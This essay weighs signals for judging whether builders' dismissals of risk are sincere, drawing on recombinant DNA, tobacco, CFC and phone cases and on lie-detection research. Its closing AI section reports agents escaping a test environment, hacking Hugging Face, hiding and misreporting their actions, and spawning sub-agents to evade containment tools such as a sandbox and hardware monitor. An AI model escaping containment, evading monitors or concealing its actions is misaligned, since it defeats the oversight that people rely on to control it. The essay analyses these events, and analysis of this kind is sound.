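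The trials involved only a few healthy people, so they could miss a rare vulnerability. For example, a person taking antibiotics might have fewer competing bacteria to crowd out a newly introduced resistant strain.

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become capable of causing epidemics. Some had already tried and failed to make it dangerous by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria. A successful gut pathogen needs many traits that work together, including the ability to cling to the intestine, resist the body's defences and damage its host, so one extra piece of DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 a pathogen. The failed attempts are stronger evidence than a record of uneventful experiments, because these researchers had been trying to produce the harm.

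The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported the consensus to the director of NIH on July 14. Ten days later, *The New York Times* ran an item headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The papers from the meeting did not appear in a journal until 1978, so the public heard the conclusion months before other scientists could check the evidence. The headline was also broader than the consensus, which concerned K-12 itself. The participants were less sure that K-12 could never pass a harmful plasmid to a hardier strain.

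The third test came closest to Pollack's original fear. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH and their colleagues used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. They inserted its complete DNA into a plasmid, put the plasmid into a weakened form of K-12, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected. The purified plasmid infected mice only after the researchers used an enzyme to cut the viral DNA free.

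That last step made the negative result much more convincing. If the cut DNA had also been harmless, the researchers might have damaged the virus while copying it. Because it still caused infection, they could conclude that the bacteria were a poor way of delivering a working virus. But when they used a bacterial virus as the carrier instead of a plasmid, some versions with two copies of the polyoma DNA did infect mice after injection.

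Later work showed why the form of the DNA mattered. Bouchard, Gelinas and colleagues (1984), in *Tumorigenic activity of polyoma virus and SV40 DNAs in newborn rodents*, found that injecting as little as 0.2 micrograms of linear viral DNA could produce tumours. Adding plasmid DNA strongly inhibited tumour formation. Tumour-virus DNA can therefore cause harm by itself, and the reassurance depends on how it reaches the body.

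### How hard the tests were

A test designed to find harm will probably give a bad result if the harm is real. The people who design the test can make that result more or less likely. The historian Susan Wright found evidence that the scientists who planned the polyoma experiment had considered its political effects. Her evidence, described in a Grist column, is a transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting where virologists discussed which bacteria to use. One said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." Another said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction", and the group chose a weakened strain.

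The choice of strain could greatly affect how much a clean result should reassure an outsider. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that bacteria can spread a tumour virus. If a test with a robust strain would detect a real danger 90% of the time, a clean result would raise the chance of safety from 50% to 91%. If a test with a weakened strain would detect the same danger only 10% of the time, a clean result would raise it to just 53%.

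A defender of the experiment could reply that NIH's rules required weakened bacteria for the riskier work, so the test matched actual laboratory practice. That justifies using the result to judge whether that work was safe, but not to relax the requirement for weakened bacteria or to reassure people about gene splicing in general. According to the column, NIH gave that general reassurance at a 1979 press conference, describing the research as "perfectly safe".

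The column also alleges that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The second allegation is hard to reconcile with the fact that *Science* published the team's mouse experiments and its tumour tests in hamsters in 1979. The column is also secondhand and hostile. But the remarks from the transcript are damaging even without these allegations, because they show scientists considering how a result might affect their own freedom to work.

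Publication limited how much the design could mislead. Other scientists could see which strain the team had used, notice the infections from the bacterial virus and argue about what they meant. The phone industry's critics couldn't examine Jerry Phillips's results on DNA damage in this way while they remained unpublished.

### Evidence or convenience

By late 1977, some of the people who had called for the pause were openly opposing new laws. In October, one signatory wrote that the available evidence no longer supported the original fear of novel organisms spreading widely. Signatories also drafted a joint statement that called their earlier apprehensions "exaggerated and unwarranted". They pointed out that researchers had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm to people or the environment.

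The safe record of the 250 studies can rule out a common harm but not a rare catastrophe. If each study had a 1% chance of causing a noticeable accident, there would be only an 8% chance of completing all 250 without one (0.99²⁵⁰). If the chance were 0.1%, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no accident. This is why the attempts to make K-12 dangerous mattered more than the safe record.

The scientists also had strong reasons to want the danger to be small. Distillations magazine reports that Berg told a senator the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Congress was considering dozens of bills, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT. Drug companies were seeking changes to the US rules by November 1976, seven months before the Falmouth meeting.

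Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that the issues faded because governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public with such interests exerted their influence, not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. The timing partly supports her argument. NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978, before *Science* had published the polyoma results, although NIH officials may already have known the results because NIH staff ran the experiment.

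Her argument explains the timing of the rule changes better than it explains why the scientists changed their minds. The wish to avoid outside control had been just as strong at Asilomar, where it helped to produce strict voluntary rules. A motive that can lead people first to caution and then to reassurance cannot by itself show that the reassurance was insincere. By 1977 the politics and the evidence had both changed, and both favored reassurance. The scientists may have sincerely accepted good evidence more quickly because it suited them.

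Their earlier warning still counts in their favour. Someone who would dismiss any danger to protect a career would probably not have published a letter that halted their own field's experiments. These scientists took a danger seriously when the evidence was thin, so their later confidence is more informative than that of a company that had never admitted any doubt. It would be less informative if they had expected the pause to win them public trust with little disruption to their work, as those who lost only seven months may have.

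The scientists also did not have the final say. NIH set the rules, held public hearings and brought more people from outside molecular biology onto its advisory committee. This was a real check, but NIH paid for much of the research and employed the scientists who ran the polyoma experiment. Science for the People, an activist group, had argued in an open letter to the Asilomar meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. NIH was more independent than a company judging its own promise, as DuPont did with CFCs, but less independent than a regulator with no stake in the research.

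After December 1978, NIH revised its guidelines roughly every three months, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with K-12. Relaxing rules in steps gives regulators a chance to stop if something goes wrong, but it protects the public only if somebody is looking for accidents. People who expect each step to be uneventful can accept this approach more easily than people who expect an accident.

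### What held up and what nobody tested

The scientists' central dismissal, that ordinary experiments with laboratory bacteria would not start epidemics, has held up. Researchers have used the technique for half a century, mostly under lighter rules than those of 1976, without causing the epidemic that Pollack feared. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it relaxed the rules, warned against using this safe record to judge the decisions made at Asilomar, because nobody there could have known it. But the record is the right evidence for judging whether the later dismissal was true.

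The record covers only part of what people feared.

| Fear | Tests in the 1970s | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| A routine experiment turns K-12 into an epidemic germ | Feeding trials and attempts to make K-12 cause disease | The dismissal held up |
| K-12 carrying viral genes spreads cancer | The polyoma experiments, with weakened bacteria | The dismissal held up |
| K-12 passes a harmful plasmid to a hardier strain | Some feeding trials | No known epidemic, though the original tests were thin |
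| Somebody builds a weapon | None | The Soviet Union pursued weapons work in secret |
| Researchers make an already dangerous germ worse | None of these three tests | Scientists still dispute the risk |

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately left weapons off the agenda. They thought the subject would cause alarm and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). But *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the convention took effect only a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend.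 Cobb thinks Meselson would have helped the participants understand the threat.

Wright thinks the omission served the meeting's purpose. In an email that Wain-Hobson quotes in *Spineless. Again*, she says Asilomar was designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. In her view, Berg and the other organisers therefore had to exclude the most basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses. A more charitable explanation is that they had three and a half days and chose the problem that microbiologists could do something about. Either way, a feeding trial that tests whether K-12 survives in the gut can't show what a government might do with a more dangerous organism.

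The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson makes a similar criticism of recent experiments that alter influenza viruses to make them more dangerous to people. K-12's safety record is little reason to think those experiments are safe. The Falmouth specialists were confident because K-12 lacked most of the traits it would need to cause an epidemic, and a flu virus already has many of those traits.

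## Which signals separated the cases

None of the nine signals cleanly separated the four dismissals that failed from the three that have largely held up. The table lists the signals from most to least useful for judging whether a feared danger is real. The private-public gap and revealed belief are the most useful for judging only whether the speaker is sincere. The ranking is a judgement based on how each signal worked and how often it appeared.

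For implants, the table concerns the denial that silicone causes connective-tissue disease. "Unknown" means that the evidence for that case leaves the question open.

| Signal | Cigarettes (failed) | Fossil fuels (failed) | Mortgages (failed) | CFCs (failed) | Implants (held up) | Phones (held up) | Recombinant DNA (held up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders' tests designed to find harm | Lawyers screened them | Yes, found warming | Unknown | Yes, found ozone loss | Company put them off | Slow | Yes, mostly clean |
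| Independent access to data | Disease rates only | Yes | House prices, otherwise unknown | Ozone, less so output | Mostly from the 1990s | Yes | Mostly |
| Private-public gap | Yes | Yes | Yes, on loan quality | Unknown | Yes, on durability | None found | Disputed |
| Track record | Broke a pledge | Scientists forecast well | Unknown | Wrong on market growth | Wrong on durability | Overstated its evidence | Raised the alarm first |
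| Stated condition | None usable | None known | None known | Yes, but vague | None known | None known | Pause until a meeting |
| Revealed belief | Mixed | Unknown | Bought homes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Paused own work |
| Protective hedging | Unknown | Yes | Rare and late | Sought substitutes, then stopped | Unknown | Unknown | Open safeguards |
| Treatment of dissenting staff | Warnings changed little | Free to publish | One warning partly heeded | Advice accepted in 1986 | Requests put off | Unknown | Open argument |
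| Verbal hedging | About the accusation | About the accusation | Little | About the accusation | Early caveat, later dropped | Little | Scientists more than officials |

### Why the counts are fragile

Private papers undercut the public reassurance in three of the four failed cases (cigarettes, fossil fuels and mortgages) and in one of the three sound ones (implants). If the unknown entry for CFCs counts as a no,

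likelihood ratio = (3 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 ÷ 3) = 2.25

A private-public gap would then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of harm from 50% to 69%. But some of the virologists who planned the gene-splicing tests talked privately about the political effects, and a strict reader could count that as a gap too. Two of the three sound cases would then have a gap, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1, which would raise the estimate only from 50% to 53%. The same reader might also exclude the mortgage emails, because they were about bad loans and not a crash. The ratio would then be 0.75, which would make a gap a slight sign of safety.

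Luck could also have produced the original count. If four of the seven cases had a gap for reasons unrelated to the outcome, at least three of those four would be failures 37% of the time (13 of the 35 ways to pick four cases from seven). A perfect split, with the signal in every failure and no sound case, would happen by luck once in 35 times. Testing nine signals would give a 23% chance of at least one perfect split by luck, assuming that the signals were independent and each appeared in four cases.

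Larger collections of cases have a different weakness, as they reveal little about how companies behave when an accusation is false. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes campaigns by the tobacco, lead, beryllium and other industries to defend hazardous products. Only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action, and many of the rest concern substances now known to be dangerous.

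### Tests and access to data

A test designed to find harm is mainly evidence about whether a dismissal of risk is true, and its value depends on how strong the test was and what it found. Paying for research proves little, since oil companies and DuPont both funded serious science and their dismissals were still wrong. The signal worked best when researchers tried to make laboratory bacteria dangerous, and it may have been misleading in the polyoma experiments, which used weakened bacteria. The absence of a test is poor evidence either way, since Dow Corning put off its studies for years and its denial that its implants caused disease still held up.

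Willingness to test is also weak evidence of sincerity. A company that expects a bad result has more to lose from commissioning a test, but only if it has committed to publishing whatever the researchers find.

Independent access to data affects how long a false dismissal can last, but it doesn't predict whether a dismissal is right. According to the European Environment Agency, makers of leaded petrol kept a near monopoly on research into its hazards from 1925 until the 1970s, which left regulators dependent on evidence from the industry. Outsiders could measure both global temperatures and brain cancer rates, yet the oil companies' dismissals turned out to be wrong, while the phone companies' have so far been right.

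Restricted access does not prove harm, however. The agency also reports that 26 American academics complained that they could not get companies' genetically modified seeds for research, but Hansen and Tickner still classed the risks of genetically modified organisms as undecided. Access is evidence of sincerity only when the builder grants it voluntarily. The cancer registries that later supported the phone industry's denial are not evidence that it was sincere, because the industry did not create them.

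### Private papers

A gap between what insiders say in private and in public is mainly a sign of insincerity. It helps show whether the risk is real only if the insiders had good evidence about the harm in question. It was a good guide for cigarettes and fossil fuels, where company scientists had studied the danger itself, but it was misleading for implants, where the most damaging private warnings were about fragile shells rather than the harm in question.

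Research on everyday lies supports ranking documents above impressions. Sanchez describes a 2002 study in which Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out. Most of the lies came to light through other people, physical evidence, a contradiction with something the student already knew, or a confession. Few came to light through the liar's behaviour. The students could report only the lies they had caught, so the study doesn't show how many lies go undetected.

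### Track records

A speaker's forecasting record is evidence of whether their claims are true, because it shows how closely their beliefs have matched the facts. The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years.

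Each year, the winning research group moved its best performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". If these people had reached the top by luck, they should have fallen toward the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they remained highly accurate two years in a row. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the year-to-year correlation in accuracy as 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Working in elite teams may have helped, so these figures don't measure individual skill alone.

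The tournaments' questions looked only a few weeks to several months ahead, as Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu explain in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought long-run catastrophes were. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts had answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The report measured their accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by then.

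Listening only to the most accurate short-run forecasters would therefore have given an outsider much the same estimates of long-run danger as listening to the least accurate. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions, but nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet.

A good general record may also not carry over to a particular subject. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on four measures of AI progress. On average, they gave the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

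In the seven cases, the track records that outsiders could check often concerned a related question rather than the dismissed risk itself. DuPont was wrong about the growth of its market, and its main dismissal later proved wrong too. Dow Corning was wrong about how long its implants would last, but its denial that they caused disease held up. Broken promises are a different kind of record because they reflect a company's honesty more than its judgement.

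### Promises, purchases and precautions

A stated condition helps show whether a company is sincere only if a company that privately feared the harm would hesitate to state it. DuPont's condition was too vague to pass that test, and no other company in the seven cases stated a usable one, so we can't tell from these cases how well a precise condition would work. A condition can also protect the public from people who are sincere but wrong, and the pause in gene splicing gave some of the same protection.

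Revealed belief is evidence only about sincerity. The mortgage insiders' home purchases are the best evidence of sincerity in any of the seven cases, but they would have badly misled anyone who took them as evidence that house prices were safe. Researchers could also compare insiders with outsiders in other industries, such as by checking whether oil executives were slower than other wealthy buyers to buy homes on low-lying coasts.

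Whether builders protect themselves against a risk they dismiss also bears on their sincerity. The oil companies' engineering precautions weakened their case for waiting but did not prove that anyone had lied. A lack of precautions can be falsely reassuring. Few mortgage insiders protected themselves against a crash, because few expected one.

How a company treats dissenting staff doesn't directly show whether its dismissal of a risk is sincere or true. Exxon let its scientists publish, and DuPont's managers accepted their scientists' advice in 1986, yet both companies' dismissals of risk turned out to be wrong. Dow Corning postponed the studies its scientists wanted, but its denial that its implants caused disease held up.

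An outsider can learn more from employees' silence at companies where staff can safely object. Suppose that, at such companies, somebody speaks out about 60% of harmful products and 5% of harmless ones. Silence is then 2.4 times as likely when a product is harmless as when it is harmful (95 ÷ 40). If staff fear for their jobs and speak out about only 10% of harmful products and 1% of harmless ones, the ratio falls to 1.1 (99 ÷ 90).

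### Words and demeanour

Verbal hedging comes last because it was hard to interpret. Cigarette, oil and CFC companies expressed plenty of doubt about the accusations against them but little about their own reassurances. Phone executives expressed very little doubt, but their denial of risk has held up.

In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) looked for subtler clues in executives' language. They collected 29,663 transcripts of US companies' quarterly calls with investors from September 2003 to May 2007, and labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to its accounts for that quarter. They used four definitions of "serious", the strictest of which required enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission over fraud or a material misstatement.

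Larcker and Zakolyukina then built a statistical model that used 19 features of the language, mostly counts of different kinds of words, to predict which calls were deceptive. They tested it on calls they had not used to build it. Given a random deceptive call and a random truthful one, the model would rate the deceptive call as more suspicious 57% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

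The model did best with chief financial officers under the strictest definition, where 275 of 16,032 calls (1.7%) were deceptive. When Larcker and Zakolyukina flagged roughly the most suspicious tenth of calls, they caught 27.3% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the truthful ones:

likelihood ratio = 27.3 ÷ 9.7 ≈ 2.8

Only 4.7% of the flagged calls were deceptive, or about 20 false alarms for every correct flag. If half of all calls had been deceptive, the same method would have been right about 74% of the calls it flagged. It is therefore more useful for checking someone already under suspicion than for searching through thousands of companies.

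Deceptive executives referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know". Deceptive chief executives also tended to use more extreme positive words, such as "fantastic", and fewer words expressing anxiety. Under three of the four definitions, deceptive financial officers used more tentative words but also more words expressing certainty. Neither difference was significant for chief executives, so the study does not support a general distrust of either hesitant or confident executives.

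These results may not apply to dismissals of long-run risk. Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that the executives knew their accounts were false, but an executive can be much surer about last quarter's sales than about a danger decades away. They could also have labeled an honest accounting error as deception and an undiscovered fraud as truth. Companies rehearse these calls, and now that the study is public, a speechwriter can avoid the suspicious words.

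Personal impressions are even weaker evidence. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges without special training or equipment tried to tell whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They identified 47% of lies but mistook 39% of truths for lies, a ratio of 1.2. The impression that someone is lying should therefore raise a 50% suspicion to only 55%.

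Several of Bond and DePaulo's findings suggest that it is hard to judge an executive's sincerity by watching them testify. Judges who saw speakers on silent video were right only 50.5% of the time, so they learned almost nothing from facial expressions and gestures. On such video, judges believed 54% of speakers who had no special motive to be believed, but only 47% of those who did. An executive whose company depends on the answer has such a motive and may look dishonest while telling the truth. In experiments that varied preparation, lies were somewhat harder to distinguish from truths when speakers had prepared. Earlier exposure to the same speaker raised accuracy only from 52% to 56%.

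*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. A flustered engineer may therefore seem less honest than a polished spokesperson, regardless of who is lying.

These experiments also differ from ordinary life in how many lies they contain. Experimenters usually make half of all statements lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines the implications. Given their average accuracy on truths and on lies, judges would be right 60% of the time if one statement in ten was a lie, but only 48% if nine in ten were.

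### How often alarms are false

To use any of these signals, an outsider needs to know the base rate, the share of similar alarms that turned out to be false. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had presented as unnecessary regulation. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

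| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

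Four of 88 is about 5%, but this is not the share of dismissals that prove right. The 11 alarms that never led to regulation could not qualify, however mistaken they were. They include claims that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have not supported. A vaccine maker that dismissed that alarm would have been right without adding to the four. (The category records only that regulators did not act, so some of the 11 alarms may have been justified.)

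Many of the undecided alarms may also prove false, including those about breast implants and mobile phones, where the builders' denials have largely held up. Some of the 88 cases, such as swine flu, had no builder whose dismissal could be right or wrong.

Seventy-five cases remain after excluding the 13 where critics considered only part of the risk or where action could create another risk. The share of false alarms among them is 5% (4 of 75) if every undecided and unregulated alarm was justified, and 63% (47 of 75) if none of those alarms was.

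The 88 cases are also not a random sample, because most came from a few works whose authors were looking for overreactions. That should have made false alarms unusually common, so finding at least 28 real risks among the cases is a good argument against those authors.

However, the count of 28 is disputed. The review first appeared as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox objected in a reply, *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), that they had labelled some highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating claimed statistical associations as proven causes. If Cox is right, some of the 28 belong among the undecided cases.

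A different sample gives a much higher share of false alarms. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had since learned more about them, and he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or advocacy groups. Efforts to win extra publicity were unrelated to whether a warning was valid.

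The choice of base rate can matter more than the signal. In the earlier example, insiders' sincere dismissals are four times as likely when a technology is harmless. If the initial chance of safety is Mazur's 42%, one such dismissal raises it to 74%. With the 12.5% from Hansen and Tickner's review (4 false alarms and 28 real risks), the same dismissal raises it to only 36%. Mazur's figure is the better starting point for a new public alarm because his cases were not limited to alarms that led to regulation, but they are few and more than half a century old.

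## AI builders who say the danger is negligible

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who became chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2018 that nobody should worry about robots taking over. Both helped build the technology and reject the warning that advanced AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Nobody can yet check their claims the way researchers checked dismissals of the risks of cigarettes and phones, so outsiders have to rely on signals to judge whether they are sincere.

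An accident of the kind people fear has already happened, on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) reports that about 700 agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and tried to hide what they had done while working to complete the test. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed security incidents. Huang and LeCun both accept that AI systems will go wrong, but they reject the idea that such failures could end in extinction.

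### What Huang has said

Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes a November 2023 *New Yorker* profile in which Huang told its writer, Stephen Witt, that he had never once worried about the technology. He compared it to a microwave oven and said, "All it's doing is processing data." When an audience member asked about the risks, Huang acted out an AI that had "somehow jumped out of the computer" and was pressing buttons on its own. He added that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

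OpenAI's agents later did part of what Huang had acted out. They left the environment that was supposed to contain them and took dangerous actions that, in OpenAI's words, "no human directed", but they were still working on a test that people had set them.

Huang also predicted in 2023 that AI would be able to reason within two or three years, which was about right. That is evidence that he understands where the technology is going, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because forecasters' short-run accuracy has been almost unrelated to their views on long-run catastrophe.

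By 2026, Huang was taking safety more seriously, but he still dismissed the risk of extinction. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (Hong, 2026) quotes him telling Axios in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". In September, he argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of hypothetical harm. He also called safety "paramount".

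In the CBS News interview that contained the "0% chance" remark, Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate but treated safety as an engineering problem (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He wanted existing laws to hold companies accountable before legislators rushed to write new ones. He also said that the industry leaders who warned of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he admitted he didn't know their motives.

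Even if Huang is right about their motives, that would not show that the danger is small, because insincere warnings and dismissals can both be correct. Critics can also make the same charge against Huang's company, which sells AI chips.

Huang's fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20%. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang said this estimate was not grounded in science or research. Hinton would partly agree, since he has called such figures a "wild guess" because nobody has enough evidence to calculate them. But a lack of evidence supports Huang's 0% no better than Hinton's 10%.

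Huang called the alarmists' track record "literally horrible". Every prediction of human extinction that has come due was wrong, but nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Their predictions about the technology itself are a fairer test, and at least one has held up. Obsolete quotes *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, on a dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, and several of his researchers tried to talk Elon Musk out of his fears. The researchers said, correctly at the time, that the best systems could play games such as Pong but were useless at anything else. Musk replied that AI was improving very quickly, and the systems of 2026 can write software and break into computer networks.

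### Denials with and without a date

Technology executives have made many statements that sound like Huang's, but they don't all deny the same thing.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | What it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Long-run danger, "unless we really mess something up" |
| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | 2018 | An AI overlord is "not something to worry about" | Danger at any date |
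| Yann LeCun | March 2023 | The problem of making AI do what people intend is "ridiculously overblown" | That the problem is as large as others think |
| Mark Zuckerberg | April 2024 | Nothing the field will work on "in the next year" is close to an existential risk | Danger from the next year's work |
| Jensen Huang | July 2026 | The idea that AI will end humanity is "complete nonsense" | Extinction at any date |
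| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | There is a "0% chance" that 2030 is the end of the world | Extinction by 2030 |

A person can deny that AI will end the world by 2030 and still be very worried about AI. If someone thinks there is a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, the chance is about 2% over four years (1 − 0.995⁴) but about 39% over a century (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If Huang had made only the September statement, outsiders would know little about his view of the long run. The July statement had no time limit, so it is the one to compare with earlier builders' dismissals of long-run harm.

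The September statement will also be a poor test of his judgement. If the world survives 2030, someone who gave a 0% chance of catastrophe will have predicted the outcome only slightly better than someone who gave 2% (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02). Zuckerberg's 2024 statement has already turned out to be right, but it deserves equally little credit, because many people who feared AI in the long run also expected to survive the next year.

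No evidence can change a probability that is literally zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero times anything is zero. Huang was speaking on television and probably meant that the chance was too small to matter. Someone who means that can say what evidence would change their mind.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Huang argued on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show* that if laboratories insist their products cannot be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down". He may have meant this mainly as a challenge to the laboratories to act on their own warnings.

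Huang's condition is weaker than DuPont's promise about CFCs, because DuPont promised to stop its own production, whereas Huang was talking about closing other companies. His condition also depends on what the laboratories say about their products, not on a measurement or an independent judge. Nvidia could make a stronger promise, such as to stop selling chips to any laboratory whose agents escape again after a given date, as judged by an outside evaluator. A company that expected more escapes would hesitate to promise that, because it would lose some of its largest customers.

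### Nvidia's stake in AI

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July, up 106% from a year earlier. A slowdown in AI development would threaten those sales. But as Hong points out, efforts to protect computers against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips. Nvidia therefore profits most if its customers respond to accidents by buying more equipment rather than by slowing down.

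This is close to what Huang recommends, but his financial interest doesn't show that he is insincere. An engineer with no shares in Nvidia might recommend the same thing. Because of Huang's interest, though, outsiders should expect this advice from him whether or not it is right, so it is weak evidence about the danger.

Nvidia could lose more than sales, according to its securities filing for the quarter. It has agreed to buy computing capacity that some cloud providers fail to sell, and it has guaranteed leases that it might have to take over if OpenAI does not meet its obligations. These commitments are good evidence that Nvidia expects demand for AI to last, but little evidence of whether it thinks AI is safe.

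The filing also lists plans by the finance chief and the general counsel to sell up to several hundred thousand shares each by the end of 2027. Executives who receive much of their pay in shares often make such plans. Even a large sale would be weak evidence that they feared extinction, because cash wouldn't protect them from it. No ordinary investment can show whether someone expects humanity to survive in the way that home purchases could show whether mortgage insiders expected a crash.

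Nvidia warned investors that concerns about the misuse of AI could lead governments to restrict its products, and that new state laws might affect its ability to release systems "capable of autonomous action". These warnings are about regulation, like an oil company's warnings about carbon taxes, so they don't show a gap between what Nvidia tells investors and what Huang tells the public. The absence of a warning about runaway AI would also mean little, because a quarterly filing mainly updates the risks in the annual report.

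### Software to contain agents

On September 28, Nvidia launched tools with two layers of protection to stop AI agents from escaping (Nvidia, 2026). The first, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The second, Sentry, runs on a separate chip on the only path between the agent's computer and the AI model that directs it. An agent that defeated OpenShell would therefore still have to get past hardware it did not control. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave the sandbox.

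Nellis (2026) reports in *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face* that an Nvidia vice president said the company's AI safety tools "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if laboratories had been using them. Outsiders should treat this as a seller's claim about a hypothetical until someone independent has tried to break the tools.

Huang does not dismiss the danger of escaping agents, so the launch does not count as protective hedging against a harm that Nvidia publicly dismisses. When Nvidia announced the tools, it acknowledged that agents had broken out at several laboratories, that some had misreported what they did, and that existing controls were insufficient. Nvidia had enough reason to build the tools without believing in the larger disaster that Huang calls nonsense, though they might also help prevent that disaster if it began with an escape.

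Nvidia also gains commercially from the launch. OpenShell is open-source software, but the full design combines it with Nvidia's own processors. (Nellis reports that the company is working with Arm and Intel to make the system work on their processors too.) Unlike an oil company's higher deck, this precaution may pay for itself even if the feared harm never comes. For example, if Nvidia's tools cost $100 million to develop and brought in $300 million of extra profit from chips, they would be worth developing even if Nvidia thought the chance of catastrophe was zero.

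The timing supports this commercial explanation. Waters (2026), in *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*, reported in March that Nvidia had released OpenShell, one of the two layers, for businesses that were reluctant to trust agents. This was before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the September launch is not good evidence that the attack had privately alarmed Nvidia's managers.

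Nvidia has its own property to protect, since it paid $13 billion for Hugging Face after the attack. If it uses the tools there, it will be protecting itself against a danger it admits. The purchase suggests that Nvidia thought such attacks were manageable, because a buyer who expected many more would have been less willing to pay that much for a company that agents had just broken into. The purpose of the launch is therefore mainly to sell a product and partly to protect Nvidia, and neither purpose contradicts what Huang was saying in 2026.

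It is harder to reconcile with his 2023 microwave comparison. A microwave oven has a switch that cuts the power when the door opens, and that switch doesn't have to stop the oven from getting around it. Nvidia's tools, according to Nellis, look for agents that create "sub-agents" to get past a block.

Nvidia's partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. ABC News notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on the list. Companies in the partnership agree on precautions against escaping agents despite holding opposite views about extinction, so an outsider cannot infer a company's view from whether it takes part.

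### LeCun's argument

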